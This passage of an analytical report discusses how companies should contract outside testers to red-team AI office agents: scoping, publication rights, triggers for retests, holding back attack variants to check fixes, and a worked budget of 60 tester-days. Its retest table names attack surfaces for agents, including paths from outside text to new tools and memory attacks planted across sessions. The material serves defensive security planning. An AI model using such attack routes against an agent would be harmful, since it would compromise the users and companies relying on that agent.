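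On 6 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would work with Hacktron. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reports that the two companies will examine whether OpenAI's systems are secure when they interact with outside services. This scope is promising because it starts with the connections that tests of a single product leave out. It also suits contracted testers better than bounty hunters, since the client can get the outside services' permission in advance.

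Four days earlier, OpenAI had announced its "security sprint" with Cathedral. In a statement that OpenAI published, Cathedral's chief executive said the work would include testing fixes as well as finding weaknesses. Both arrangements are too new to have published results, so they are evidence of what OpenAI wants from outsiders, but they don't show how much more outsiders find this way.

Such contracts would be stronger if the company and the testers chose the targets together, because a company working alone tends to leave out routes it hasn't thought of. For financial firms, a separate intelligence provider proposes attack scenarios, the testers judge whether they are feasible, the firm chooses at least three, and the supervising authority approves the plan. An ordinary company could simply reserve a fifth of the contract for targets that the testers propose after their first week.

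The right to publish affects coverage less directly. Under the AI code, developers must not retaliate against independent evaluators who test a released model within agreed limits, and they normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. This should attract researchers who work for reputation as much as money. Financial firms' testers need permission to disclose results, but the firm must send its supervisor a summary and a plan for fixing each problem. A company that can't safely publish its office agent's flaws could still tell customers what the testers had access to and what they left out. Similarly, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research would publish the terms and scope of their Hugging Face investigation along with their findings.

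### What should trigger a retest

A test result applies to one version of an agent, and a new model, system prompt or tool can invalidate it. The AI code calls for light tests at chosen points in a model's life and a full assessment when there is reason to doubt the earlier one. Reasons include further training, new tools, new uses, a serious incident with a similar model, and better testing methods. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. Developers must also update the report on their most capable models every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or another exception applies.

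Finance has light and deep tests as well, but at much longer intervals. The Austrian regulator's guidance, FMA's *DORA*, requires appropriate tests at least once a year on all systems that support critical functions. According to the security company Blaze, threat-led tests are usually no more than three years apart. The ECB (2025) can change how often the banks it supervises must do them. A firm may sometimes use its own staff, but it must use outside testers for every third test. Three years is far too long for most agents, since one that changed every month would go through 36 versions between tests.

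Here is how a company might adapt the code's triggers for an office agent.

| Change | What to test before release |
|---|---|
| New model, including any fallback model | All saved attacks, then new attacks written against this model |
| New system prompt or filter | Saved attacks, then attempts to get around the change |
| New tool, data source or permission | Every route from outside text to the new capability |
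| Longer memory, or memory that more people share | Attacks planted in one session and triggered in another, from different accounts |
| An incident elsewhere or a newly published technique | The same attack, as soon as possible, even if the agent has not changed |

The company also has to notice a change before the testers' contract can trigger a retest. If the company rents its model from an AI developer, it should use a fixed version where it can, or ask for notice of updates.

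To retest a fix, testers need some attacks that the engineers have not seen. As Google found with Gemini, a defence that stops old attacks may fail against new ones. Suppose testers have 40 working variants of one attack, and they explain the weakness fully but give the engineers only 30 of the variants. If none of those 30 works after the fix but six of the other ten still do, the engineers have blocked particular wordings and left the weakness in place. Testers should hold back only variants and report every weakness, because the company can't fix one it doesn't know about.

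The detailed finance rules require testers and defenders to replay the attack within ten weeks of the active phase, but the firm's plan for fixing the problems can come later. So even under these rules, defenders may learn a great deal from the replay without finding out whether the fixes work. A contract for testing an agent should set aside paid days for testing fixes, even if the first round finds little.

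### Sixty tester-days, in one block or several rounds

Suppose a company has 60 tester-days for its office agent over a year. It can hire three testers for 20 days each in January, or save some of the days for later. Each tester needs six days to learn the system and another day to catch up each time they return. The company makes a large change in April, July and October, and each change introduces one simple failure that a short retest would catch before release.

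The agent also has a chained failure that takes one tester ten days to find. We assume for now that good notes and a saved copy of the agent let testers continue where they left off.

| Plan | Days left for searching | Searching on later versions | Chain found | Exposure to new simple failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block: three testers for 20 days | 42 | 0 | January | 18 months in all |
| Four equal rounds: three testers for 5 days each time | 33 | 33 | October | None |
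| Mixed: three testers for 12 days, then two for 4 days in each of three rounds | 36 | 18 | July | None |

Testers get the most time to search with the single block, and they find the chain soonest. But the simple failures introduced in April, July and October stay open for nine, six and three months, until the following January.

Equal rounds are a poor choice. The testers spend all five days in January learning the system, so the company pays for a first report with no findings. They also find the chain nine months later than they would with the block.

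Testers on the mixed plan catch the new simple failures, and they find the chain in July if the assumption about notes and saved copies holds. If each change to the agent instead forces them to restart their search, none of them gets more than six consecutive days of searching, and only the block, with 14 consecutive days, is long enough to find the chain.

The trade-off is therefore between one deep search of a version that will soon be out of date and shallower searches of the versions people use. A single block of testing makes sense before launching an agent that could do serious damage, particularly if employees can retest it afterwards. The mixed plan is better for an agent that changes every few months at a company with no internal red team, provided the same testers return.

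The later rounds do not need fixed dates. If the company decides in August to let the agent pay invoices, it should be able to call the testers back before that feature goes live instead of waiting for October. Testers will probably charge for staying available, which would leave less of the budget for the 60 days to spend on testing.
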